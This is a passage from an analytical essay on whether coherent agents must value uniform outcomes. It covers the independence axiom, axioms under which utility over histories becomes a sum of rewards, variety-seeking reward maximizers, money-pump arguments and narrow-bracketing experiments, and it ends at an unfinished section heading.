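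In an earlier defence, from 2010, the pseudonymous Academian doesn't redescribe the outcomes, but suggests that calling the parent indifferent means only that the parent wouldn't give up any chance of something important to toss the coin. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that this can explain only slight preferences. It has a more serious complaint about redescribing outcomes: if we can always add another detail, no pattern of choices could violate independence, so the axiom would rule nothing out unless something limited which details count. Redescription also creates a technical problem. The theorem assumes that the agent can rank every lottery over its outcomes, including one that gives a 90% chance of "Robbie gets the good after a fair toss" and otherwise nothing to anybody. It is hard to say what that lottery would be, since a fair toss gives Robbie only a 50% chance.

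An agent that values variety can avoid these difficulties. To capture fairness, we have to include in the outcome facts about what might have happened. But "fifty libraries and fifty workshops" describes only what is in the building, so it belongs in the outcome if anything does.

### Whether giving up independence helps variety

An agent can therefore value variety without giving up independence, and giving it up isn't enough to produce variety. An agent that values a building by adding up the values of its rooms, and likes libraries best, might be so pessimistic about lotteries that it violates independence. It would still fill a hundred rooms with libraries, because furnishing a building involves no lottery.

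Garrabrant's rule can favour mixed outcomes because it multiplies conflicting utilities. Suppose one member of a couple cares only about the number of libraries and the other only about the number of workshops. In a building with a hundred rooms, the product of their utilities is greatest for an even split, at 50 × 50 = 2,500, and is 0 for any uniform building. But an agent that satisfied all four axioms would also choose the even split if its utility function were this product.

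The two agents disagree about a coin toss between a hundred libraries and a hundred workshops. Under Garrabrant's rule, each member expects 50 rooms of the kind they like, so the toss is also worth 50 × 50 = 2,500, and the couple is indifferent between the toss and the mixed building. If a uniform building were slightly cheaper, so that they could afford 102 rooms instead of 100, the toss would be worth 51 × 51 = 2,601, so they would toss the coin and live in a uniform building. The agent that kept independence would still build fifty of each, because both uniform buildings have a utility of 0 and the toss therefore does too.

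## When preferences over histories reduce to a sum of rewards

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards, an agent usually tries to maximize its total reward over time. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected value of such a total. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give each complete history a utility, but they don't require that utility to be a sum of rewards for the individual steps. The argument for uniformity therefore can't get its first premise, that every coherent agent values a history by adding up its steps, from the axioms alone. Economists and computer scientists have worked out which further conditions an agent's preferences must meet for the utility to be a sum.

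### Stationarity

The economist Tjalling Koopmans, in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), considered plans for consumption over an endless future. One of his conditions, stationarity, is that a shared first day makes no difference to how the agent ranks two plans. If (x, c) is the plan that starts with x today and continues with c from tomorrow, then:

(x, c) ≽ (x, d) if and only if c ≽ d

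Everything in c and d happens a day earlier on the right than on the left. In an example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

Koopmans also assumed that how an agent ranks options for today doesn't depend on the future, and some technical conditions. According to Becker and Boyd's survey *Recursive Utility* (2002), assumptions of this kind lead to a utility function of the form

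U(x, c) = W(u(x), U(c))

where u(x) is the utility of today's consumption and W combines it with the utility of everything later. W could be a discounted sum, u(x) + δU(c), but it doesn't have to be. It might, for example, make the future count for less after a good day.

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, get a sum by adding the condition that tradeoffs between today and tomorrow don't depend on what comes later:

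(a, b, c) ≽ (a′, b′, c) if and only if (a, b, d) ≽ (a′, b′, d)

Stationarity extends this from days 1 and 2 to days 2 and 3, and so on. These pairs overlap, as in Gorman's theorem. Under some technical conditions, the agent then ranks plans by u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Because u is the same every day, an agent that can always have its favourite thing will choose it every day.

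People's choices don't always fit the added condition. *History-Based Choice between Consumption Streams* (Ghazaryan, 2018) discusses an experiment in which George Loewenstein asked 37 students whether they would rather go to a fancy French restaurant this weekend or next. When they would eat at home on the other weekends, 84% chose next weekend. When both options also included a lobster dinner two weekends away, 54% chose this weekend. So at least 38% of the students switched, even though the lobster dinner came at the same time in both options. They may have wanted to spread out the treats. John Hicks had objected to sums over time in 1965 for a similar reason. He thought the amount someone would give up today for more consumption on a later date should depend on what they expect to consume around that date.

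### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, look for the conditions under which utility is a sum of rewards in reinforcement learning. In their model, the agent's action takes the world from one state to another, possibly at random. A transition consists of a state, an action and the next state, and a trajectory is a finite sequence of transitions. The agent ranks lotteries over trajectories. Debreu's theorem doesn't apply directly, because transitions can't be combined freely. For example, a transition that starts in the kitchen can't follow one that ends in the garden.

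Their first additional axiom is memorylessness. Suppose a trajectory τ ends in state s, and L and M are lotteries over what happens from s onwards. Then, with a dot for "followed by":

τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M

The agent can therefore ignore how it reached s when deciding what to do next. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find this reasonable because the state in their model already contains everything relevant to predicting the future. They show that an agent satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and memorylessness if and only if its utility has the form

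u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

where t is a single transition, r(t) is its reward, and m(t) is a positive number that multiplies the value of everything afterwards. The proof is short. By memorylessness, the agent ranks possible futures the same way whether or not t comes first. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are unique except for scale and zero point, so putting t first can only multiply the utilities of those futures by a positive number and add a constant. The multiplier is m(t) and the constant is r(t).

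For example, the agent that assigned a utility of 1 to one good day and 1.5 to two gives a good day a reward of 1 and a multiplier of ½, and a bad day a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. It prefers a good day to a bad one whatever happened before, so it is memoryless, but a second good day adds only half as much utility as the first.

Economists had already found this formula. In *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, Kochov (2015) credits Larry Epstein with the general version. Kochov also explains that, without uncertainty, stationarity allows many ways of combining today's outcome with the future. But when stationarity also applies to uncertain plans, today's outcome can only multiply the value of the future and add a reward.

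Even a memoryless agent may want a mixture. Suppose a rich dinner is worth 10 but halves the value of all later dinners, while a light dinner is worth 6 and doesn't affect them. Two days of dinners are worth:

- Rich, then rich: 10 + ½ × 10 = 15
- Rich, then light: 10 + ½ × 6 = 13
- Light, then light: 6 + 6 = 12
- Light, then rich: 6 + 10 = 16

The agent's favourite plan is a light dinner followed by a rich one. With more days, it would eat light dinners until the last day. It saves the rich dinner for the end because there are no later dinners to spoil, not because it values variety. If there were no last day, and later rewards were discounted enough to keep the totals finite, the agent would face the same future every evening, so the best dinner tonight would be the best every night.

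### From multipliers to a sum

To get an ordinary sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two trajectories that end in the same state, L and M lotteries that start from it, and N and K any other lotteries. Then for any probability p:

{p(τ₁·L), (1−p)N} ≽ {p(τ₁·M), (1−p)K}

if and only if

{p(τ₂·L), (1−p)N} ≽ {p(τ₂·M), (1−p)K}

N and K can differ, so the axiom is about how strongly the agent prefers L to M, compared with how strongly it prefers K to N. Memorylessness prevents the past from reversing a preference, and additivity also prevents it from strengthening or weakening one.

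The agent with good and bad days violates additivity. Let p be ½, L a good day, M and N bad days, and K a lottery with a ¾ chance of a good day and a ¼ chance of a bad one. If the earlier day was bad, the first lottery is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 and the second ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.375, so the agent prefers the first. If the earlier day was good, the first is worth ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.75 and the second ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.875, so the agent prefers the second. Additivity rules out such reversals by requiring every multiplier to be 1, so u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ).

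Under a still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, a trajectory's utility depends only on its start and end states. The utility of a trajectory from s to s′ is φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ gives each state a number. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest chess and tennis as examples, because only the result matters. In figure skating and diving, how the athlete gets to the end matters too.

### Temporal indifference

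Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from histories of observations and actions, without assuming that the agent sees the complete state of the world. They point out that the four axioms already give a sum of rewards if rewards can depend on the whole past. The reward for a step t after a history h can simply be the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

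If the reward at each step is the resulting change in utility, the rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, whatever the agent wants. But an agent with limited memory may be unable to calculate this reward. Bowling and colleagues therefore ask when a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step, is enough to represent the agent's preferences.

Their answer is a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For any lotteries A and B over histories, and any step t:

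{1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A), γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B} ~ {1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B), γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A}

In words, putting t before both A and B multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. When γ(t) is 1, the axiom becomes:

{½(t·A), ½B} ~ {½(t·B), ½A}

Suppose a coin flip will decide between a wonderful holiday and a dull one, and one of them will begin with an hour's wait at the airport. An agent that satisfies this version doesn't care which holiday has the wait. It has a 50% chance of waiting either way, and to the agent, the wait doesn't change how much better the wonderful holiday is.

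Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold if and only if preferences over lotteries maximize the expected value of a utility function satisfying u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). If γ(t) is 0, nothing after t matters, as when a game ends. The fifth axiom is equivalent to additivity if γ is always 1, and to memorylessness if γ can be any positive number.

### An agent that wants a new dish each day

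Suppose an agent cooks rice or pasta every evening in a kitchen that is always restocked by the next day, so the kitchen's state never changes. The agent's utility is the number of different dishes it has eaten. Rice alone and pasta alone are each worth 1, so it is indifferent between them. After pasta, though, rice brings the total to 2 and more pasta leaves it at 1:

rice ~ pasta, but pasta·rice ≻ pasta·pasta

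This violates memorylessness. If τ is last night's pasta, L is rice tonight and M is pasta tonight, the agent is indifferent between L and M but prefers τ·L to τ·M. Memorylessness still fails if the agent likes rice slightly better on its own, because after a night of rice it would want pasta. Temporal indifference fails too, because the difference between rice and pasta is 0 without a past and 1 after pasta, and no γ multiplied by 0 gives 1. The agent also violates stationarity, for the same reason.

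David Abel and colleagues had already given a similar case in 2021, in work on the limits of Markov rewards. In their example, an agent has the same two actions available in each of two states, and the only acceptable policies take different actions in the two states. A Markov reward can't make both of these policies better than both of the policies that repeat an action, because the two pairs have the same combined value. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the general result that, in any finite environment of this kind, there is a way to divide policies into good and bad that no Markov reward can express.

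### Putting the past into the state

The agent that wants new dishes can still maximize a sum of rewards if the state includes a list of the dishes it has eaten. Its reward is 1 for a dish that isn't on the list and 0 for one that is. In every history, these rewards add up to the number of different dishes eaten, which is the same utility as before. For example, rice, pasta and rice again gives 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. "Restocked kitchen, pasta eaten" and "restocked kitchen, rice eaten" are now different states, so a memoryless agent can choose differently in each.

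With this list in the state, the agent's preferences satisfy even path-obliviousness, the strongest of the three axioms, because the utility of any trajectory is φ at the end minus φ at the start, where φ is the number of dishes on the list. The same preferences violate even the weakest axiom when the description of the states omits the list.

The larger state can make the agent's problem much harder. Each dish is either on the list or not, so n dishes give up to 2ⁿ lists for every state of the kitchen. Ten dishes give up to 1,024 lists, and thirty give up to about a billion. Thirty ticks on a menu are enough to record any one of those lists, but an agent that learned a separate value for every state could have about a billion values to learn for each state of the kitchen.

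The smallest record that lets the agent evaluate plans step by step is the set of dishes it has tried. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, develops a method for finding such a record. Two histories can share a state if the physical situation is the same, the agent evaluates every common plan for the future equally after both, and this remains true after any common next step. Haskell applies the method to amounts of consumption, but we can use the same test for dishes. The order of past dinners doesn't matter, because the agent cares only about which dishes it has tried. But {rice, pasta} and {rice, soup} must stay separate, because soup would be new after the first and not after the second. In general, any two different sets lead to different values for some future dinner, so no two can share a state.

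Other kinds of variety need less memory. Suppose pasta is worth 10 and rice 9, and the agent gets a bonus of 5 for eating something different from the night before. Alternating is worth about 14.5 a day, compared with 10 for pasta every day, so the agent will keep alternating. It only has to remember yesterday's dinner. If it wanted something different from each of the last six dinners, it would have to remember them in order, to know which one would drop out next. With thirty dishes, there could be up to 30⁶, or 729 million, such lists.

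A reward-maximizer can therefore want variety forever. Its utility is additive over time, but the argument for uniformity also requires each dish to contribute the same amount whenever the agent eats it, and here pasta is worth 15 after rice and 10 after pasta. This can happen in ordinary reinforcement learning without added memory. For example, a robot rewarded for each parcel it delivers has to keep going back for another.

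Adding the past to the state arguably makes the axioms too easy to satisfy. If the state includes the entire history, only one past leads to each state, and memorylessness no longer restricts how the agent ranks complete histories from the start. It is therefore fair to object to treating "it maximizes a sum of rewards" as informative when states can include anything. We have to decide what states can include before additivity restricts the agent's preferences at all, but this objection doesn't help to derive uniformity.

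Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's reason for memorylessness suggests limiting the state to information that helps predict the future. Last night's dinner doesn't help predict what the restocked kitchen will contain, so we would leave it out. But an agent may need different information to evaluate a future than to predict it. For example, an agent that prefers new dishes can predict the result of cooking pasta from the stove and the ingredients, but it needs to know what it ate before to evaluate that result. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the state when preferences depend on it.

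An agent's designer could also keep the list and supply the rewards. The list must then be part of the designer's description of the state, but the agent might never see it. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by applying their axioms to the designer's preferences over what the designer observes. An agent that couldn't see the list or remember its dinners would find that pasta sometimes earned a reward and sometimes didn't, and it couldn't predict which.

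### Rewards for a whole pattern of behaviour

Some recent work scores an agent's behaviour as a whole instead of summing rewards. In a general-utility Markov decision process, the score can be any function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. With rice and pasta, the score might be the sum of the square roots of their shares of dinners. As with the paperclips and staples, this is 1 for the same dinner every night and about 1.41 for an even split.

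However, it matters whether the shares come from one life or from an average over many. An agent could toss a coin once and then eat only rice or only pasta for the rest of its life. Averaged over a very large number of lives, half the dinners are rice and half are pasta, so the policy scores 1.41, although no single life contains any variety. The agent would prefer the coin toss to either of its results, which violates independence. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) points out that methods designed for infinitely many trials can do badly when performance is judged on only a few, and develops a method for a single trial. If the agent instead maximizes the expected score of its one life, the coin toss is worth 1, and the agent satisfies the axioms while preferring a varied life.

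To get an even split in a single life, the agent has to know what it has already eaten. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) distinguishes Markovian policies, which depend only on the current state, from non-Markovian ones, which can depend on the whole history. In the unchanging kitchen, a Markovian policy could toss a coin every evening, but this would give exactly five dinners of each kind over ten days only about a quarter of the time, while a policy that keeps count can do it every time. The 2025 work converts the single-trial problem to an equivalent "occupancy MDP", in which the agent can plan with a record of its visits so far. This record can be much smaller than the full history. For example, a hundred dinners chosen from three dishes have 3¹⁰⁰ possible sequences but only 5,151 possible tallies.

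Agents may also need such records for reasons unrelated to variety. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses between actions that pay 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it chooses whichever reward it didn't get the first time. It does this only to make the total come to 1, although it looks as if it wants one of each. Abel and Ho mention 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on agents that keep a running "stock" for goals of this sort, such as keeping a total within a range.

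## Whether an agent that likes variety can be money-pumped

An agent that wants a new dish each day may pay to swap one food for another, and later pay to swap back. The professor who paid the dean $60 and ended up with the original job did much the same. If liking variety exposed an agent to losses like the professor's, coherence would count against liking variety after all.

### The fruit cycle

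In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales describes an agent that starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent seems to prefer bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots, which violates transitivity. But Bales points out that it may want different fruits or vegetables at different times, first a banana, then a carrot, then an apple.

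An agent that likes variety could have wants like these. Whether the trades leave it worse off depends on when it eats. Suppose it has a standing order for one item of food a day, currently an apple, and can change the order for a penny. Each kind of food is worth 1 the first time the agent eats it and 0.5 every time after that, and a penny is worth 0.01. Three days could go as follows:

| | Food eaten | Pennies paid | Utility |
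|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never trades | apple, apple, apple | 0 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 |
| It trades once each morning | banana, carrot, apple | 3 | 3 − 0.03 = 2.97 |
| It makes all three trades on the first morning | apple, apple, apple | 3 | 2 − 0.03 = 1.97 |

An agent that trades once each morning pays three pennies to get two new foods instead of two repeated apples, a change worth 1 to it. If it made the same trades before eating anything, it would pay three pennies and gain nothing.

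Trading every morning wastes a penny, because the agent could eat the apple on the first day and pay only for the banana and the carrot, for a total of 2.98. But nobody has exploited the agent, since it still does far better than if it had never traded. *Money-Pump Arguments* likewise says that paying for something you could have kept for free suggests that something is wrong with your preferences, but missing the best available result need not. Suppose someone keeps offering you a little more money, without end, but takes it all back if you never stop accepting. However sensible your preferences are, you could always have had more by stopping later.

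### Comparing whole histories

An agent has been exploited if it knew which offers were coming and still ended up with a history it ranks below the one in which it refused them all. Both histories must cover everything the agent cares about, including what it ate and how much money it had left.

Other descriptions of money pumps agree with this test. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, says that the victim is better off in no respect, and a participant in the online discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* counts even "intangibles". Money matters only because most agents want it. *Money-Pump Arguments* notes that giving money away isn't irrational if you don't prefer having more of it.

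An agent can't be money-pumped if it has a utility for every complete history, knows what offers are coming and picks the best plan. It could plan to refuse every offer, so the plan it picks is at least as good as that. It also has no reason to abandon the plan halfway. If apple, banana, carrot was the best history at the start, it is still the best of the histories still possible after the agent eats the apple. None of this requires utility to be additive over the meals. When the offers depend on chance, maximizing expected utility keeps the agent's plans consistent in the same way, so it also avoids the money pump for independence.

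The agent could still lose money to someone who knows more than it does. It might pay 40 pennies for a banana just before the seller starts giving them away. But *Money-Pump Arguments* doesn't count such losses as a sign of irrationality, because they come from missing information.

### A rule that someone can exploit

Some agents that seem to like variety can be money-pumped. Suppose an agent follows the rule "always take what I do not have" and will pay a penny for each swap. Before lunch, it has an apple and an exploiter has a banana. The agent pays a penny to swap, then another to swap back, and so on. After a hundred swaps, it has its apple again but has paid 100 pennies, as much as its lunch is worth.

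The rule goes wrong because it depends on what the agent is holding rather than what it eats. An agent that compares histories would value a swap by how much it adds to the whole history. If it has eaten neither food yet and is considering only one lunch, an apple and a banana are worth the same, so it won't pay to swap. If it ate an apple yesterday, a banana is worth 0.5 more than another apple, so it will pay up to 50 pennies for the banana and won't take less than 50 to go back to the apple. An exploiter therefore can't profit by selling it the banana and buying it back.

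This protection requires a fixed rate of exchange between variety and money. Suppose an agent has already eaten apples this week and is ordering Friday's lunch. In the mornings it would pay up to 50 pennies for something new on Friday, but in the evenings only up to 20. On Monday morning, an exploiter charges it 40 pennies to change Friday's apple to a banana. On Monday evening, the exploiter pays it 30 pennies to change the order back. If this happens every day through Thursday, the agent loses 40 pennies in total and still gets an apple.

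The rate can depend on what the agent has eaten. A tenth new food might be worth less than the second, and a banana might be worth nothing extra to an agent that has just had one. But the agent must always rank the same two histories the same way. If its ranking is transitive and every trade leads to a history it ranks higher than the last, no series of trades can leave it with a history it ranks below the one it started with.

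### Foresight and memory

The agent ordering Friday's lunch might notice the money pump and refuse to trade. In *a confusion about preference orderings*, nostalgebraist argues that this kind of planning would protect even an agent with cyclic preferences. On this view, a money pump works only on an agent that takes whatever looks better at each step. Such an agent would do badly with ordinary preferences too, because it would never accept a small loss now to reach something much better later.

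Foresight isn't always enough, though. The philosophers Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, constructed a pump for agents that plan ahead. Suppose that an agent is thinking only about tomorrow's lunch. It prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a carrot, and a carrot to an apple, and it starts with an apple. It knows that an exploiter will make up to three offers:

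1. The agent can pay a penny to keep its apple and receive no more offers.
2. If it refuses to pay, it can swap the apple for a banana, which ends the offers.
3. If it refuses the banana, it can swap the apple for a carrot.

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. It would accept the carrot, because it prefers a carrot to an apple. If it refused the banana, it would therefore end up with a carrot, so it would accept the banana. If it refused to pay the penny, it would then end up with a banana, and it would rather have the apple and be a penny poorer. So it pays, although it could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers.

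This money pump wouldn't work on the agent that values a new food at 1 and a repeated one at 0.5. Whatever it has eaten so far, it prefers any new food to any old one and is indifferent within each group. Its favourites change from day to day, but its preferences on any given day contain no cycle to exploit.

Another objection is that money-pump arguments ignore what an agent can remember. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. They could avoid losing money by making a plan and sticking to it, as a resolute agent would. According to the post, decision-tree separability, which treats out-of-reach options as irrelevant, amounts to assuming that agents have no memory.

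Johan Gustafsson, who also wrote *Money-Pump Arguments*, answered a similar complaint in an online comment. He claims that once a better option has gone, an agent has no reason to turn down the best of what is left just because the better option used to be available. This doesn't assume that agents have bad memories.

One can doubt this answer, as resolute agents do, but an agent that likes variety doesn't need to settle the question. It has to remember what it has eaten, and decision-tree separability allows that. Yesterday's apple is part of every history that the agent can still reach, so it can affect today's choice. The principle only prevents the choice from depending on what the agent could have had and no longer can, such as a banana it turned down last week. For an agent that wants to eat many different foods, that banana matters only in that bananas will still be new.

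### Deciding each part alone

An agent can also fail to get the variety it wants even if it trades with no one. Suppose it chooses each day's food without considering the other days. Taken alone, an apple is as good as a banana or a carrot, so the agent sees no reason to pay a penny to change its order. It eats three apples and ends up with 2, when it could have had 2.98.

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, studied a similar failure with money. They repeated an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people make two choices that appear on the same sheet of paper:

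- a sure gain of £2.40, or a 25% chance of gaining £10 and otherwise nothing
- a sure loss of £7.50, or a 75% chance of losing £10 and otherwise nothing

Many people take the sure gain in the first choice and the gamble in the second. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50. That is 10 pence better in either case, so nobody who wants more money has a reason to choose the first pair.

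Rabin and Weizsäcker ran the experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. Each person saw only one version. In one, the researchers combined the choices in advance and asked people to pick one of the four possible totals.

| Version | People | Chose the worse pair |
|---|---|---|
| Two choices, real money | 53 | 28% |
| Two choices, imaginary money | 44 | 34% |
| Two choices, imaginary amounts 100 times larger | 48 | 54% |
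| Four combined options, real money | 45 | 0% |

Rabin and Weizsäcker also put hypothetical choices to a representative sample of Americans, using dollar amounts 100 times those in the table's first row. When the two choices were separate, 66% picked the worse pair, compared with 6% when they saw the combined options. Showing the combined options had a weaker effect in another example. People first chose between nothing and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600, then between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Choosing nothing and the second gamble is worse by $50 on average than choosing the first gamble and the sure loss. About half of the respondents chose the worse pair when the choices were separate, and 29% still did when they saw the combined options. Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation for this.

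They estimated that people made about 89% of the decisions separately, a practice known as narrow bracketing. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk, so it is less reliable than the difference between choices in the separate and combined versions. That difference is strong evidence that many people would have chosen differently if they had added up the results.

Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that the problem is very general. Suppose someone would give up to £3 on average to avoid a gamble, but only £1 to avoid the same gamble with every result £20 lower. If we offer to replace each gamble with a sure amount, they will accept £2.50 less than the average of the better gamble but refuse £1.50 less than the average of the worse one. The opposite choices would have left them with the same risk and £1 more.

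To be safe from this, a person's attitude to a gamble must stay the same when a fixed amount is added to all its results. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. Apart from plain indifference to risk, a typical utility function of this kind is u = 1 − e^(−rx), where x is the total amount of money and r is a positive number. If the total comes from two payments, x and y, then:

1 − u = e^(−rx) × e^(−ry)

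Whichever option the person takes for x, an independent gamble on y multiplies the average of e^(−rx) by the same positive number, so they can choose x without thinking about y. But this utility function is multiplicative, like that of the agent with good and bad days, rather than additive.

Even these people can choose badly if the two gambles depend on the same event. Suppose one gamble wins £10 if a coin lands heads and loses £10 if it lands tails, while the other does the reverse on the same toss. Someone who dislikes risk enough might pay £1 to avoid each gamble, losing £2 in total. Keeping both gambles would have lost them nothing, because the results cancel out. Rabin and Weizsäcker connect this to a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If gambles can be linked in this way, a person who decides on each one separately can end up with a worse total unless they are neutral about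 risk.

For a risk-neutral person, the utility of two payments is their sum. Someone who insisted on making each choice separately would therefore have some reason to adopt an additive utility function. But they could avoid the same losses without becoming less risk-averse by looking at both gambles before choosing. Similarly, the agent with the standing order could stop wanting variety, so that three apples would no longer disappoint it, or it could plan its three meals together. The loss shows that it shouldn't combine non-additive preferences with separate decisions, but doesn't show which one it should give up.

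### When two outcomes count as different

The whole-history test depends on what a history includes. Bales avoids the cycle by treating a banana on the first day and a banana on the second as different outcomes. He refers to earlier work on this kind of redescription by the philosophers Philip Pettit and John Broome.

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses Broome's best-known example. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home if he could go mountaineering, but not if the alternative were Rome. Staying at home is therefore two different outcomes, and when they are counted separately, his preferences no longer form a cycle.

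Gustafsson argued that cyclic preferences among three options are a problem even if nobody offers any trades, because someone choosing from all three would prefer another option to whichever one they chose. Levy replies that preferences between pairs needn't settle a choice among three. If Maurice can choose among home, Rome and the mountains, he may be happy with Rome, because going there seems cultured rather than cowardly.

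Broome saw that unlimited redescription of outcomes would make transitivity empty, so he proposed a limit. As *Money-Pump Arguments* states it, we should treat two outcomes as different if and only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The book instead treats two outcomes as the same if and only if reason requires indifference between them. When two outcomes are so unlike that reason forbids both a preference and indifference, the book's rule treats them as different, but Broome's treats them as the same, which seems wrong.

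The book's rule classes Maurice's stay at home by whether it is cowardly, which solves a practical problem with the example. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome", because mountaineering would then be an alternative too. But he could face a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward. If his preferences still formed a cycle, someone could use it to money-pump him.

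The rule also stops an agent from avoiding money pumps simply by saying that it prefers a banana to "an apple and a penny less, when I could have kept the apple for free". Gustafsson thinks the agent should be indifferent between this apple and any other that leaves it with the same amount of money. The chance to keep the apple for free is gone, so regretting it is like letting a sunk cost affect a decision. Someone who hates feeling foolish might reply that the feeling is part of the outcome.

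Variety is a much easier case because, as with the libraries and workshops, it is part of what happens. The agent can also choose directly between eating an apple after an apple and eating an apple after a banana, if it chooses before either meal. The agent that trades each morning loses nothing by its own standards, so its trades can't show that reason requires indifference between these histories when the foods are equally tasty. Anyone who insists on that indifference is already assuming that the other meals can't matter, and would have to defend the assumption on other grounds. Under that assumption, we would have to describe each meal without mentioning the others, and a preference that changed from day to day would look inconsistent.

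### Whether anyone can be pumped over complete histories

In the discussion below the post, Nostalgebraist worries more generally that if preferences are about complete histories of the world, an agent that pays to go round a cycle may simply like that history. A money pump would then prove nothing, and neither would similar arguments about bets. Nostalgebraist adds that hardly anyone has immediate preferences between complete histories, and that people work out which life they would prefer from their preferences about the things that happen in it.

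A commenter replied with the example of someone who likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and who pays $1 to swap every Saturday and Monday. This costs them about $104 a year, but they wear the shirt they want each day, so nobody is exploiting them.

Now suppose that for next Monday they prefer yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. They have a ticket for a red shirt. They swap it for a yellow ticket, swap that for a green one, and then pay $1 to get the red ticket back. On Monday they wear the red shirt they would have worn anyway, but they have $1 less. They care only about their money and which shirt they wear on which day, so the trades have left them worse off by their own standards.

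The example works because the person doesn't care about the tickets. If they enjoyed swapping tickets, the enjoyment might have been worth the dollar. Nostalgebraist is right that no series of trades would exploit every possible agent, since an agent could value the trades themselves. But once we know what an agent cares about, we can treat histories that differ only in other ways as equally good, and then look for a cycle. For an agent that wants to eat different foods, the relevant facts are what it eats and how much money it keeps.

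The agent can give each such history a number using only a list of the foods it has tried and a record of what it has paid, so it doesn't need to imagine its whole life to compare them. This doesn't settle whether an observer who knows only that such numbers exist could predict anything.

### Whether money pumps favour additive utility

Money pumps give an agent that likes variety a reason to choose by a consistent ranking of histories. If the agent follows a rule such as "always take what I do not have", or changes how much it will pay for novelty between morning and evening, an exploiter can take its money without giving it any more variety. The agent can prevent this by keeping track of what it has eaten and what a new food is worth to it.

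How much this matters in practice depends on who the agent deals with. Bales argues that an exploiter would need to know about the inconsistent preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have something suitable to trade. He notes that companies face ruthless competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Perhaps nobody exploits these cycles, or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses. An agent with a slightly inconsistent taste for novelty could likewise go years without meeting anyone who profited from it.

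None of this favours additive utility. The variety-loving agent would pay up to 50 pennies to change a repeated apple to a banana, and at 49 pennies it still gains 0.01 by its own standards. An additive agent that was indifferent between the two foods would pay nothing for the change, but an additive agent that loves apples would pay for an apple, because wanting something always means being willing to give something up for it.

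The agent also has no reason to make itself additive as a precaution. Bales describes an AI with cyclic preferences that is designing its successor. Removing the cycle means removing one of its preferences, so the successor might spend resources on something the original AI considers worse than useless. The agent that likes variety would object similarly to an additive successor. If the successor scored every apple, banana and carrot at 1, it wouldn't pay to change its order and would eat three apples. The original agent values that history at 2, and it could have had 2.98 by keeping its own preferences and planning its meals.

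This changes little when decisions must be made separately. Suppose the agent must send a hundred builders to furnish a hundred rooms, and they can't communicate once they leave. If each builder chose the best furnishing for one room, they might build a hundred libraries. But the agent can tell them before they leave to put libraries in the odd-numbered rooms and workshops in the even-numbered ones, so that half the rooms become libraries and half workshops.

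## Whether coherence limits what a utility function can be about

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour at all maximizes expected utility for some utility function. Imagine a robot that only twitches. After each possible history, it makes one particular movement. We can give that movement a utility of 1 and every other movement 0, and add up the numbers over time. The robot then gets 1 at every step and could not have done better. (If a wrong movement could keep it running for longer, we also have to give it 0 forever after a mistake, so that it gains nothing by making one.)

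The same recipe works for a robot that always picks the option labelled "A". Neither robot seems to want anything, so it is hard to say what exploiting it would mean. Letting utility functions be about histories allows an agent to value variety, but it also allows these robots to count as maximizers. Some people therefore suspect that utility functions shouldn't be about histories. If they had to be about something narrower, coherence would rule out more behaviour, possibly including valuing variety.

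### What expected utility predicts

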